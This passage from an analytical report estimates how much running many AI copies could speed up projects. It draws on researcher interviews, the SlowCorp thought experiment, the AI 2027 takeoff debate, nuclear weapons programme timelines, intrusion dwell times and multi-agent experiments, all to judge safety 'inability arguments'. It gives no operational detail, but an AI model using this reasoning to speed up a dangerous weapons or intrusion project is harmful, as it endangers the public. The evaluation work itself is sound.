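These figures can give a rough estimate of w, the share of a project spent waiting for experiments. The copies cannot shorten this waiting. The rest of the project becomes between 30 times faster, if only the copies' speed helps, and 900 times faster, if their number helps fully as well. A 2-fold speedup then implies that w is about half, and a 20-fold speedup implies that it is between 2% and 5%. Five people in the same industry therefore disagree about w by a factor of ten or more.

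This w is not the serial fraction. The scenario changed both the number of copies and their speed, and extra speed shortens even work that cannot be divided, so the answers do not isolate the effect of more copies. The researchers also expected better-designed experiments, which would reduce the amount of work as well as the time it takes.

The interviewers also asked about separate sources of speedup, such as experiments without bugs. The third researcher's four factors multiply to between 400 and 20,000, but that researcher's direct estimate for overall progress was 20. The fifth researcher's factors multiply to about 1.5, compared with a direct estimate of 3 to 10. Most of the factors apply only to the experimental part of a project, and they overlap, so their product is not the speedup of the whole project. A task network avoids this error because it adds durations along a chain, and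 speeding up a task can save no more than the time it originally took.

### SlowCorp

Ryan Greenblatt's thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary companies that use the same total computing, and varies the researchers' time and number separately. An H100-year is one H100, a chip for AI work, running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
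|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading company today | As at a leading company that hired quickly | Like the world's 100 best |
| Total computing (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose 200,000 AI researchers each work 50 times as fast as a human. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the time or less. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should speed up progress by a factor of at least about 10. Greenblatt's best guess is 20. Someone who thinks automation would hardly speed up research should also think SlowCorp would hardly fall behind NormalCorp.

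Fifty times as much time to think shortens every thinking task, including those on the critical path, while extra staff help only with tasks that can be divided. Greenblatt accounts for this limit by raising the staff ratio to the power 0.7 for the increase from 800 to 4,000 staff, and to the power 0.3 for the increase from 4,000 to 200,000. Five times the staff then counts as 3.1 times the speed, and fifty times the staff as only 3.2 times.

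The comparison assumes that gains and losses are symmetrical, which they may not be. Greenblatt gives the example of a wheat field, where losing most of the water ruins the crop but a hundred times as much water would not help. Companies have probably balanced their spending on staff and chips, so a shortage of staff could hurt more than a surplus would help. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because research computing has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and progress has continued. A commenter on the post argues that the real limit may be the number of experiments at close to the largest scale, since some methods do not work on small models. One of Forethought's interviewees similarly said that training a model on human feedback works for GPT-3 but might not improve GPT-2.

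The thought experiment can test whether someone's views are consistent, but the 10 and the 20 are one person's guesses, and nobody can check them against SlowCorp. An evaluator could adapt it by asking experts how long their last project would have taken with the same staff working at half speed, and how long with half the staff at full speed. The difference between the answers would indicate how far the work can be divided among staff.

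### The dispute over AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI goes from automating programming to exceeding humans at every mental task within about a year. The scenario depends on very large speedups. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each stage to the next, and how much AI would speed up that work.

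| Stage reached | Speedup of AI software research | Years humans alone would need to reach the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4, or none if the first such system can already do the next stage's work |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 |
| Better than humans at every mental task | 2,000 | – |

The forum post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that speedups of this size require AI to accelerate almost every part of the work. In the comments, its author imagines 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gives little help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays as slow as before, so the whole can go at most 100 times faster. Two of the four speedups in the table exceed that limit.

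Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection. They argue that the time researchers now spend on an activity does not cap the overall speedup, because AI could change how much of that activity is necessary. Suppose that carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not speed it up. Amdahl's formula then gives a maximum speedup of 2. But if AI chose experiments that each taught researchers ten times as much, they would need only a tenth as many to make the same progress. The objection does not account for this possibility. In a task network, it would be a new route with less work, so a ceiling calculated from the old route would not apply. But the argument depends on AI being much better than people at choosing experiments, and Kokotajlo and Lifland support that mainly with a survey of eight researchers and their own judgement.

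A second reply is that the forecast defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that does the best human researcher's whole job 30 times faster, with 30 times as many copies, so no part of the job stays at human speed. If 1% of the work cannot be divided at all, one copy still does it 30 times faster, and the limit on the overall speedup rises from 100 to 3,000. The post's author accepted that the Amdahl argument rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the forecast's stages. But a system that good at everything may take much longer to build than the forecast allows.

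Another commenter reversed the usual argument from Amdahl's law, suggesting that humans may be slow at research because they are bad at some crucial part of it. If AI is strongest at that part, it could speed up the whole far more than its average ability suggests. But in the seven-task project, an AI that did task E in one week instead of 12 would save only three weeks, because another chain would become critical. The argument holds only if AI is also strong on every other chain that is nearly as long.

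The speedups come from asking for multipliers. For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland first multiplied separate factors and got 417, which they rejected as too high. They then got 26 from a series of questions about hypothetical companies and 24 from Forethought's interviews, and settled on 25. The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuition, and they published a revised model in December 2025.

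Judging by the replies, the main candidates for a limit are waiting for computers and any activity that the forecast overlooked. The post's author wanted somebody to list everything that goes into making a better model, and a commenter suggested six groups: algorithm research, engineering, data, safety testing, product work and data centre construction. This list begins to answer the first question in the exhibition table, but it lacks the links and minimum durations that an evaluator would need to calculate a span for AI research.

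## What records of past projects can show

A record of a finished project shows how long the work took, which an expert can only estimate. But most records give one duration for one team, and that is not enough to calculate a serial fraction.

### One duration for one team

Suppose ten people catalogue a town's archive in 20 weeks. The span is at most 20 weeks, because no chain of tasks can have lasted longer than the whole job. The work is at most 200 person-weeks, the total time the ten people had. If they were busy throughout, the work is exactly 200 person-weeks, and f is at most 20/200, or 0.1. It could be far less if, for example, the ten simply shared out the boxes and 100 people could have finished in two weeks.

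A record of a past project shows a time that somebody achieved, so it can disprove a claimed minimum duration. It can't establish the minimum that an inability argument requires, because another team might finish faster.

Records of idle time narrow the range. Suppose the timesheets show that the ten people worked for 120 person-weeks and waited for the other 80. If nobody waits while a task is ready, the longest remaining chain of tasks gets shorter whenever someone is idle, as in the proof of the lower bound on speedup. At most nine people can be idle at once, so somebody was idle for at least 80/9, or 8.9, weeks, and the span is at least that long. The serial fraction then lies between 0.07 and 0.17. But people also wait because managers organise the work badly. In that case the records don't support a minimum span of 8.9 weeks, and a safety claim based on it is too strong.

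A second record helps more. Suppose 20 people catalogue a similar archive in the next town in 14 weeks. Amdahl's formula makes the duration a + b/N, where a is the serial part and b is the part that divides among N people:

20 = a + b/10

14 = a + b/20

The solution is a = 8 and b = 120. One person would need 128 weeks, f is 0.06, and the maximum speedup is 16. The Karp–Flatt formula is the same calculation with the smaller team as the baseline.

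The result depends heavily on how similar the two jobs were. If the second archive was 10% smaller, a full-sized one would have taken the 20 people 15.6 weeks, which raises the serial part to 11.1 weeks and lowers the ceiling to 9. Few records are precise enough to reveal a 10% difference. If the evaluator drops the assumption that Amdahl's formula gives the exact duration, and uses only Brent's lemma and the limit of 200 person-weeks, the span could be anything from 4.2 to 14 weeks.

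A log with the start and finish dates of every task gives more information about the links. If one task began before another had finished, it did not need the other's final result, so each overlap rules out a link. But two tasks done one after the other may not be linked. In the best two-person schedule for the seven-task project, one person does B, C and F in turn, so the log shows a 28-week chain from A to G, although C never needed B. A three-person team's log would show B and C overlapping, which would rule out the false link. Logs are therefore most useful when several teams have done similar work in different orders.

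### The Manhattan Project

The American effort to build the first atomic bomb during the Second World War was a crash programme, a project that accepts almost any cost to finish early. According to the official history, *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), President Roosevelt approved the first research in October 1939 and the full-scale programme on December 28, 1942. The United States dropped a bomb on Hiroshima 136 weeks after the second approval.

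Brown and colleagues' network gives 260 weeks with unlimited resources, almost twice as long as the American project took from 1942. The starting points differ, since the network is for a medium-sized developing country, while the United States in 1942 had a huge industrial economy and three years of research behind it. Counting from October 1939, the American project took 303 weeks. An evaluator should therefore not treat 260 weeks as a minimum for every group, and should ask how much of the project a group has already finished.

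The head count does not determine f either. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses the project's own personnel report, which lists peak employment as 125,310 in June 1944. Even if that many people had worked there for all 31 months, the total would be under 4 million person-months. That is a rough upper limit on the work, and the 136 weeks are an upper limit on the span from the start of 1943, but the ratio of span to work can't be calculated from two upper limits.

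Wellerstein estimates that the Manhattan Project had employed about 485,000 people in total by August 1945. The total was that high because of turnover, which averaged 17% a month among construction workers at one large site and 20% at another. Some paid hours therefore went into hiring and training replacements, which a team of AI copies would not have to do.

The project's managers made two decisions that matter for the task network. In May 1942, a committee could not tell which of four methods for one stage of the work was best, so it recommended pursuing them all. In November the managers dropped one method and took the other three to full-scale plants, skipping the usual small trial plants. They also fixed the plants' designs before the research was finished, knowing that later findings would force changes.

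Starting several methods at once improves the odds that one works in time. If each of four methods had an independent 50% chance, there would be a 94% chance that at least one worked. This takes up to four times the work on that stage. Hymans points out in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* that two of the American methods succeeded at almost the same time, so with hindsight one would have been enough for a first weapon.

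Overlapping the phases meant that steps planners would normally put in sequence ran in parallel. An invented project with 12 months of research, 8 months of trials and 18 months of building would take 38 months in sequence. If the builders start after 6 months of research, skip the trials and spend 5 months on repairs, they finish in 29. In the real project, taking this risk led to repeated shutdowns, and the first units of one plant did not all run together until April 1944, four months late.

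The links between research, trials and building were precautions against waste, so a group that accepts the waste can ignore them. For every link in a network, an evaluator should ask whether the next task is impossible without the earlier result or only risky. Copies of an AI make the risk easier to accept when a mistake means redoing a calculation or rewriting a program, but they do little to lower the cost of rebuilding a plant.

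The waste also distorts any estimate of f based on the payroll. The 4 million person-months include all the repairs and the work on methods that turned out to be unnecessary. One patient worker could have avoided both. Dividing the span by that total makes f too small and the ceiling too high, so a safety claim based on them is too cautious.

### How long states took to build a bomb

Hymans counts seventeen states that have launched dedicated nuclear weapons projects. He measures each project from the decision to seek a bomb until the first successful test, or until the state had usable weapons without a test.

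| Projects started | Number | Succeeded | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | about 7 years |
| Since 1970 | 10 | 3 | about 17 years |

States had abandoned six of the seven newer projects that had not succeeded, and Iran's was unresolved. The successful projects took from 3 years (the United States) to 29 years (North Korea).

An inability argument depends on the fastest projects, so the 3-year record matters more than the averages. If the next project resembled the ten successes and was equally likely to fall anywhere in their order, it would have a 1 in 11 chance of being the fastest. Counting all 17 projects, and treating the abandoned ones as slower than the fastest success, lowers the chance to 1 in 18. An evaluator would need 19 comparable projects to put the chance of beating the record at only 5%, and there have not been that many. These estimates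 also assume that the new project resembles past ones, which a project with thousands of AI copies would not.

Each duration is also uncertain. Hymans calls all lists of past nuclear projects "quite unreliable", partly because states still hide what they did. The Syrian project came to light only in 2007, after the dataset that Hymans started from was published. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, warn that start and finish dates are ambiguous and that researchers seldom check whether their findings hold with other dates. North Korea's project took 26 years rather than 29 if its failed test in 2006 counts as the end.

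Researchers disagree on how many projects there were. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme and ten that acquired weapons. One published summary of the paper puts the number that launched programmes at 17, and another puts it at 16. Hymans added Yugoslavia to the older dataset and removed Argentina, having concluded from a detailed study that it never had a weapons project.

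Abandoned projects have no time to success, so leaving them out makes the average too short and a safety claim too cautious. Political delays have the opposite effect, since they lengthen the recorded time without adding to the span. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), an essay that updates Hymans's figures, attributes much of the slowdown to leaders who interfered in technical decisions and drove out professional judgement. Iraq spent about $1 billion over nearly a decade and was still not close to a weapon. China took nine years and finished three years ahead of its target, under a manager who left decisions to the experts.

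If that explanation is right, a long project may reflect bad management. A group using AI copies could have equally bad leaders, but its workforce would probably not lose heart or resign in the way the essay describes. An evaluator who took 17 years as typical for such a group would probably overestimate how long its project would take.

The data cannot be used to compare large and small teams either, because they contain no head counts. Wealth is not a substitute measure of team size. States that succeeded had an average income per person of $3,773 in 1990 dollars when they started, compared with $5,520 for those that failed.

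### Forecasting from a reference class

*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) describes a standard way to forecast from past projects. The planner chooses past projects similar to the new one, works out how the quantity of interest varied across them, and places the new project in that distribution. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the idea as a remedy for the planning fallacy.

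*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains that the method moves the best guess towards the average of the reference class and widens the range to match the spread of that class. If promoters expect a British railway to cost £4 billion, the planner adds £1.6 billion for an even chance of staying within budget, or £2.7 billion to cut the risk of an overrun to 10%.

According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, the project researcher Bent Flyvbjerg found that 91.5% of projects went over budget, over schedule or both, and that the mean cost overrun was 62%. Among computing projects, 18% exceeded their budgets by more than half, and these projects had an average overrun of 447%.

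Some kinds of project keep closer to schedule. *The Hidden Biases in Production Planning* gives a mean schedule overrun of 17% and a median of 0% for 437 pipelines. At least half were therefore on time or early, and a minority of very late ones raised the mean.

Suppose an evaluator making a safety claim takes a 100-week plan and adds the mean overrun to get 117 weeks. At least half of past projects would have finished by week 100, so 117 weeks is a poor estimate of the shortest possible time. Governments look at the late end of the distribution because they use the method to avoid promising too much, but an evaluator needs to know how many projects finished well ahead of plan and by how much.

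According to the Hong Kong study, the method assumes that the new project will do no better or worse than similar past ones. AI copies would undermine that assumption for every task they speed up. It is more likely to hold for work that people and physical processes would still do, such as construction and deliveries, so an evaluator could use reference classes for those tasks alone. Even for ordinary projects, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues identify open questions about the method's validity and limits in a critical review accepted in October 2025.

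### Timelines of computer intrusions

Companies that investigate break-ins often publish timelines of them. A common measure is dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's arrival and discovery. Discovery can come before or after the intruder reaches the goal, so dwell time may be shorter or longer than the project an evaluator wants to time.

Timelines also cover only the intrusions that somebody detected, and quick ones may be more likely to escape notice. Suppose that half of all intrusions take 5 days and half take 50, and that defenders have a 2% chance of noticing an intruder each day. They would catch about 10% of the quick intrusions and 64% of the slow ones before they ended. Slow intrusions would then make up 87% of the published cases, and an evaluator who treated those cases as typical would make the safety claim too strong.

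Elapsed time is also a poor guide to work. A timeline might run for 30 days but show only 40 hours of activity. In the other 680 hours, the intruder may have been asleep, busy with other victims, or waiting for something that only the victim could do. More copies would remove the delays from sleep and other victims, but not the waiting. Depending on how much of the quiet time was spent waiting for the victim, the span could be anywhere from less than two days to 30 days.

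An evaluator would need to know the reason for each gap between recorded events and how much preparation came before the first one. The traces that investigators find on the victim's machines seldom show either. Intruders' own records might, but few become public.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun has left an unusually detailed log of AI research. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight specialised chips, and every record is a dated program that anyone can read. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, analysed the log in April 2026 and counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, the records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

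In July 2026 METR estimated that the 82 records set by then had taken about 1,650 hours of labour in total. For records since January 2025, each 1% improvement took about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour.

METR estimated the 16 hours in two ways. Two prolific contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that improved the time by 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours from the changes in each record. These estimates came to 10 hours per 1%, but they were too low for the six records, so METR multiplied them all by 1.58. METR calls the result highly uncertain and also tried $1,000 and $10,000 per 1%.

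These figures measure work, but an evaluator also needs the span, and neither the order of the records nor the calendar is a reliable guide to it. Each record starts from the previous one, but the span would be the full 1,650 hours, and f would be 1, only if every record had to wait for the last and nobody could share the work on any of them. The calendar mostly reflects how the volunteers spread out their hours, since they took about 100 weeks to do work that one person could have done in 41 weeks at 40 hours a week.

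The interviews suggest that much of the work inside each record could be done in parallel, because most of the time went on ideas that failed. For one record, a contributor spent about 20 of 25 hours looking for an idea and up to 5 hours adjusting it. If many copies searched at once and found the idea almost immediately, the adjusting would still take those 5 hours, so the maximum speedup would be fivefold.

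Suppose that a fifth of the work on every record is serial in this way. The log is then consistent with two extremes. If each record had to wait for the one before it, the span would be 330 hours and the ceiling would be 5. If all the records were independent, the span would be the serial part of the longest one. The longest of the six in the interviews took 40 hours, which gives a span of about 8 hours and a ceiling of about 200.

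Some of the links between records are probably real. One contributor improved a record after someone else's suggestion, and conversations between contributors inspired later ideas. Record 12 depended on a newly released software library, so it also had to wait for people outside the speedrun. But the records changed many different parts of the training program, and some of those changes would probably have worked in another order.

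An evaluator could test this, because the code is public and a training run takes minutes. For each pair of records, they would remove the earlier change and check whether the later one still helped. The 82 records form 3,321 pairs, and each would need repeated runs because training times vary. Some changes would also need rewriting to fit the altered program. The resulting task network could replace the guesses about links with experimental results, but removing one change at a time would miss cases where either of two earlier changes was enough for the later one to help.

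The log also omits some work. It contains only successful records, so METR had to estimate the effort behind the failures. One contributor also reported about 500 hours of thinking and discussion over a year that did not belong to any single record. Adding those hours to the 1,650 would raise the total by 30%. If people could have divided that work among themselves, the span would barely change and the ceiling would rise by almost 30%, so an evaluator who left it out would make the claim too strong.

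The model's small size has the opposite effect. One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", whereas most researchers Forethought interviewed said the bottleneck was the time experiments take. Both can be right, because a speedrun attempt now takes less than two minutes and training a leading company's largest model takes far longer. Research on large models therefore probably has a higher serial fraction than the speedrun, so a ceiling taken from the speedrun would be too high for that research.

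## Speedups measured in teams of AI agents

Records of past projects rarely show teams of different sizes doing the same job. Experimenters can arrange this with AI agents by giving a job to one agent, then to two copies, then to three, and timing each team. Most of the teams researchers tested in 2026 had fewer than 15 agents. OpenAI's run with 10,000 agents had no single-agent run for comparison, so it provides less evidence about speedup.

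### Twenty programming subtasks

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (March 2026) reports the most direct test of Amdahl's law on AI agents. The experimenters gave teams of one to five agents 20 subtasks, each of which was to write one short function and check it against tests supplied in advance. They prepared three such sets, for a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data and a program that draws images. They also set which subtasks had to wait for others, in three different patterns. If all the subtasks take equally long, the pattern alone determines the limits on speedup.

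| Pattern | Longest chain | Independent subtasks | f | Ceiling | Best possible speedup, five agents | Amdahl's formula, five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 3.57 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.19 |

A perfect team could beat Amdahl's formula on all three patterns, and by the widest margin on the highly parallel one. Five agents can finish 20 subtasks in the time one agent takes for four, and the chain of two fits easily into that time.

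Each team consisted of copies of one model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The experimenters ran every combination five times. In the first experiment, they assigned the subtasks in advance and gave each chain to a single agent. Teams sped up most on the highly parallel pattern, less on the mixed one and very little on the highly serial one, where the average speedup was 1.13. Amdahl's law predicts this order.

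Even on the highly parallel pattern, the speedups were below the formula's curve. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash caused most of the shortfall, and the Claude teams were not measurably below the curve. But even five agents exactly on the curve would get only about 70% of the speedup that the pattern allows.

### What the 2.19 averages

The experimenters give a speedup of 2.19 for the highly parallel pattern, but they do not give the team sizes or models behind it, or say whether it is a mean or a median. To calculate a serial fraction from it with the Karp–Flatt formula, an evaluator would have to assume a team size, and the answer depends heavily on that assumption.

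| Assumed team size | Serial fraction from a speedup of 2.19 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.09 (impossible) | – |
| 3 | 0.18 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 3.1 |

The true ceiling for this pattern is 10, so every ceiling in the table is much too low. In a dangerous project with unknown dependencies, an evaluator relying on these ceilings would greatly underestimate how much copies could help.

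The size of the shortfall is also unclear. Amdahl's curve averages 2.74 over teams of two to five agents and 2.39 if single-agent runs are included, so a speedup of 2.19 is 20% or 8% too low, respectively. An evaluator should use separate times for each team size and model, and can generate them with the experimenters' published code.

### Losses caused by poor coordination

In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks and sent each other messages about them. The median speedup over all runs fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so a typical team was slower than one agent working alone. Agents edited the same file at once, rewrote files a teammate had finished, and started functions before their dependencies were ready. In one run, three agents claimed the same subtask in the first round, and one agent planned to round numbers to two decimal places while another planned to round to three.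 The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19.

Choosing their own subtasks helped the agents in one way, by shortening waits. Agents worked in rounds, and everyone had to wait for the slowest reply. The median wait was 2.6 seconds per round when the experimenters assigned the subtasks and 1.4 seconds when agents could pick up any unfinished subtask.

The experimenters repeated runs that exceeded the limit on rounds and left out those that still failed. They also let agents declare their own subtasks complete without checking that the tests passed. Both choices probably inflated the measured speedup of the second set of teams, so using it in a safety claim errs on the side of caution.

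The two experiments used the same models and subtasks and differed only in how the work was shared out, so the drop to 0.88 is not evidence that copies are useless. A group that wanted to finish quickly would assign the subtasks in advance, as in the first experiment. An inability argument that relies on agents being badly organised therefore fails if somebody organises them better.

Token counts are a poor measure of work. On the highly serial pattern, teams with assigned subtasks used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent. Some of the extra tokens were idle chat, and in one Gemini run 45% of the replies achieved nothing. If an evaluator counted all of those tokens as work, the speedup ceiling for that pattern would be 7.3 instead of 1.25. This error is cautious, but it is large enough to make a sound inability argument look worthless.

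### The critical path of an agent team

In these coding experiments the experimenters chose the dependencies. For most jobs nobody knows them, and an evaluator has to work them out from what the agents did. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, published in November, defined two costs for a system in which a main agent sends batches of questions to helpers and waits for their reports. Both costs count steps, and a step is one use of a tool such as a web search:

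sequential cost = main agent's steps + all the helpers' steps

critical-path cost = main agent's steps + the steps of the slowest helper in each batch

The sequential cost and the critical-path cost are the work and the span of the run, measured in steps, and the work divided by the span is its average parallelism. Suppose the main agent takes 10 steps and sends out three helpers, which take 20, 30 and 40 steps. The sequential cost is 100 and the critical-path cost is 50, so the ratio is 2 and f is 0.5. If a fourth helper repeats the 40-step search, the sequential cost rises to 140 and the ratio to 2.8, but the answer arrives no sooner. Wu and colleagues warn about this, and recommend reading the ratio together with the critical-path cost, the accuracy and the tokens used.

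Researchers tested four versions of one system on questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The versions differed only in how their agents were trained.

| Training | Correct answers | Critical-path steps per question | Ratio | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 72.5% | 403 | 1.35 | 0.74 |
| Main agent only | 70.4% | 422 | 1.42 | 0.70 |
| All agents, equal credit for the team's result | 71.0% | 323 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
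| All agents, credit adjusted for the quality of each report | 73.5% | 244 | 1.71 | 0.58 |

Training only the main agent raised the ratio but lengthened the critical path, so an evaluator who looked only at f would think the system had become faster. The last version's critical path was 39.5% shorter than the starting point's, and its answers were slightly better. If the evaluator had measured the starting point and reported 403 steps as the minimum, better training of the same model would have disproved the claim.

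The measure leaves out step durations, messaging time and competition for machines, so Wu and colleagues call the ratio an idealised speedup. It also treats the main agent's steps as a single chain and assumes that every batch depends on the one before. Some of those links may only reflect how the system usually orders its work, in which case the true span is shorter.

### Larger crews and more chips

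Research projects are harder to time than coding subtasks or web searches, because nobody knows in advance which experiments will work. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) let a crew of agents organise its own research. Some agents analyse past results and propose experiments, while others run them. The usual crew has nine agents, but the researchers also tried crews of two, four and 14 on three tasks.

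| Task | 2 agents | 4 agents | 9 agents | 14 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a side effect of drugs (higher is better) | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.867 | 0.843 |
| Predicting a property of proteins (higher is better) | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.506 |
| Improving the training of a small language model (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9778 | 0.9777 | 0.9821 |

The largest crew never performed best, and on the protein task the smallest crew did. Most entries come from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence. But repeated runs of the language-model task with nine agents had a standard deviation of only 0.001, and the largest crew's result on that task was worse than the others by four times that.

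The three smaller crews reached the same quality on the language-model task, so they can be compared on speed. Gao and colleagues project that the crew of two would need about 26 cycles, the crew of four about 10 and the crew of nine about 8, where a cycle is one simultaneous turn by every agent. Nine agents would then be 3.25 times as fast as two. But the researchers ran the agents one at a time, so they didn't measure these times. The projected counts are the number of experiments in each run (51, 38 and 71) divided by the size of the crew. They include every experiment in a run, although the crew of nine had its best result by about experiment 45. They also assume that all the agents share the experiments perfectly, even the analysts, who don't run any, so they can't be used to estimate a serial fraction.

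Gao and colleagues measured how giving a fixed team of agents more chips affects its speed. The team averaged 9.7 minutes per experiment with one chip, 6.4 with two and 4.4 with four, which are speedups of 1.52 and 2.18. The Karp–Flatt formula gives serial fractions of 0.32 and 0.28, which would limit the speedup to a little above 3. Each experiment trains a model for five minutes, so with one chip almost half of the time went to the agents' reasoning and to reading and writing files. Gao and colleagues attribute the limit to this overhead and expect to reduce it by starting the next experiment as soon as a chip is free.

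The ceiling of 3 therefore applies to the number of experiments their software finishes per hour. As with Gustafson's larger simulations, four chips allow more experiments in a day, but this does not show that the research reaches a given result 2.18 times sooner.

### Four agents for the price of one

In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (October 2026), Tan, Zhou and colleagues compared one agent with four that worked separately and split the same amount of money equally. On average over three runs, the four scored 21% higher than the single agent on a programming contest problem and 10% higher on an optimisation problem, and wrote code for a simulated chip that needed 14% fewer cycles. They did no better at training a small language model.

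If every agent spends money at the same rate, four agents use up the budget in a quarter of the time. The four did better than one agent on three tasks and equally well on the fourth, which suggests a speedup of four or more. A team of four can't be more than four times as fast as the best single worker, so the single agent here must have been working badly.

Tan and colleagues show why. An agent that works for a long time carries its whole history with it, and its changes get smaller and more cautious. In the runs on the chip code, 532 of the single agent's 763 completed turns produced nothing to test and used two thirds of the money spent on the model. Unlike in the earlier exponential example, where the chance of success was the same each week, the chance here falls as a search goes on, so several fresh searches beat one long one.

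A single agent can get some of the same benefit by restarting with its history cleared. When Tan and colleagues deleted a stuck agent's history and restarted it from its best solution, its next 30 attempts improved the result by 4.5%, compared with 1.6% without the restart, and cost about half as much. An evaluator estimating how long one copy would take should therefore time an agent that restarts occasionally, because timing one that never restarts overestimates both T1 and the speedup from copying.

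The best results came from four agents that could see each other's solutions and restarted together from the best one. This adds a serial part, because every agent must wait for the best solution to be chosen before starting the next round. On the contest problem, the first restart raised the average score by 11.2%, the second by 4.8% and the third by 1.7%.

### Waiting for experiments

When experiments take hours or days, the agents are idle most of the time. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent designed an image-recognition model over about ten weeks, running about 100 experiments in sequence on a shared cluster of machines. The agent was active for roughly 10% of that time, and the rest went on training or waiting in the queue for a machine. This agrees with what most of Forethought's interviewees said.

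If the agent thought infinitely fast, the project would still take nine weeks, a speedup of 1.11. But the span may have been shorter than nine weeks, because Safdar and Saadeldin allowed only one experiment at a time so that the effect of each change would be clear.

Many of the experiments probably did not depend on each other. After each experiment, the agent kept the change if it improved the model and discarded it otherwise, keeping nine of the first 18. Changes 14 to 18 all started from the design accepted at change 13, and the agent discarded all five. Five copies of the agent with enough machines could have tested them at once, unless the agent needed one failure to think of the next idea. The longest single training run took about six days, and the project could have finished in little more than that if no experiment had needed another's result. The span could therefore lie anywhere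 between about six days and nine weeks. Extra machines might also shorten the six-day run, because each run in the largest phase used only two chips.

A group with thousands of copies of a model but few chips would stay near the upper end of that range, while a group with many chips could move towards the lower end. So for AI research, an evaluator needs to know how much computing power a group has as well as how many copies it can run.

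### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run in September 2026 used far more agents than any of these experiments. About 10,000 agents reached the proof in 88 hours, so the span, counted from what the model knew at the start, was at most 88 hours. The run used at most 10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours. If all of them were useful work, f was at most 88/880,000, or 0.0001.

The bound is one divided by the number of agents, whatever the problem. OpenAI's run on the related Euler problem used nearly 100 agents, so the same calculation gives an f of at most about 0.01. This bound is 100 times higher than the first only because OpenAI used a hundredth as many agents.

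The weak point is the assumption that every hour was useful. OpenAI asked some groups for a proof and others for a disproof, and at most one could succeed. Agents with the same training also tend to repeat each other's ideas. A single agent would not have known whether to try for a proof or a disproof, but it could have avoided much of the duplication. The bound on f weakens as the share of wasted hours grows.

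| Share of the agent-hours that one agent would have needed | Work (agent-hours) | Serial fraction at most | Ceiling at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 880,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 88,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 8,800 | 0.01 | 100 |

The number of agents is also uncertain. The Next Web describes roughly 10,000 running at the same time, while TechSpot writes "as many as 10,000", which could be a peak. If the average was 5,000, the first row would become 0.0002 and 5,000. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* reports that the agents wrote 130 billion tokens. Over 880,000 agent-hours, that is about 41 tokens per second for each agent, a plausible speed for a model writing continuously. The total is therefore consistent with 10,000 busy agents, but it doesn't show that their work was useful.

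The 88 hours also leave out the 17 hours that noze counts for writing the proof in a form that a computer could check, which bring the total to 105. Neither figure includes work done before the run. Scientific American reports that two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had been working on the problem for several years by then, so the agents did not start from scratch.

Like any record of a past project, the run can disprove a claimed minimum duration but can't establish one. It shows that a problem this hard doesn't have to take months. But OpenAI picked this success from several problems it had set its agents, and the failures might have had longer chains of dependent steps. The problem required only thought, with no deliveries or physical processes to wait for. An evaluator therefore has little ground for claiming a low ceiling on the speedup for the parts of a dangerous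 project that also require only thought.

### How many researchers can work at once

The economist Phil Trammell of Epoch AI treats the number of agents that can usefully work together as changing over time. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he points out that economists' usual models of research assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots, where no number of engineers could double productivity in ten minutes because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

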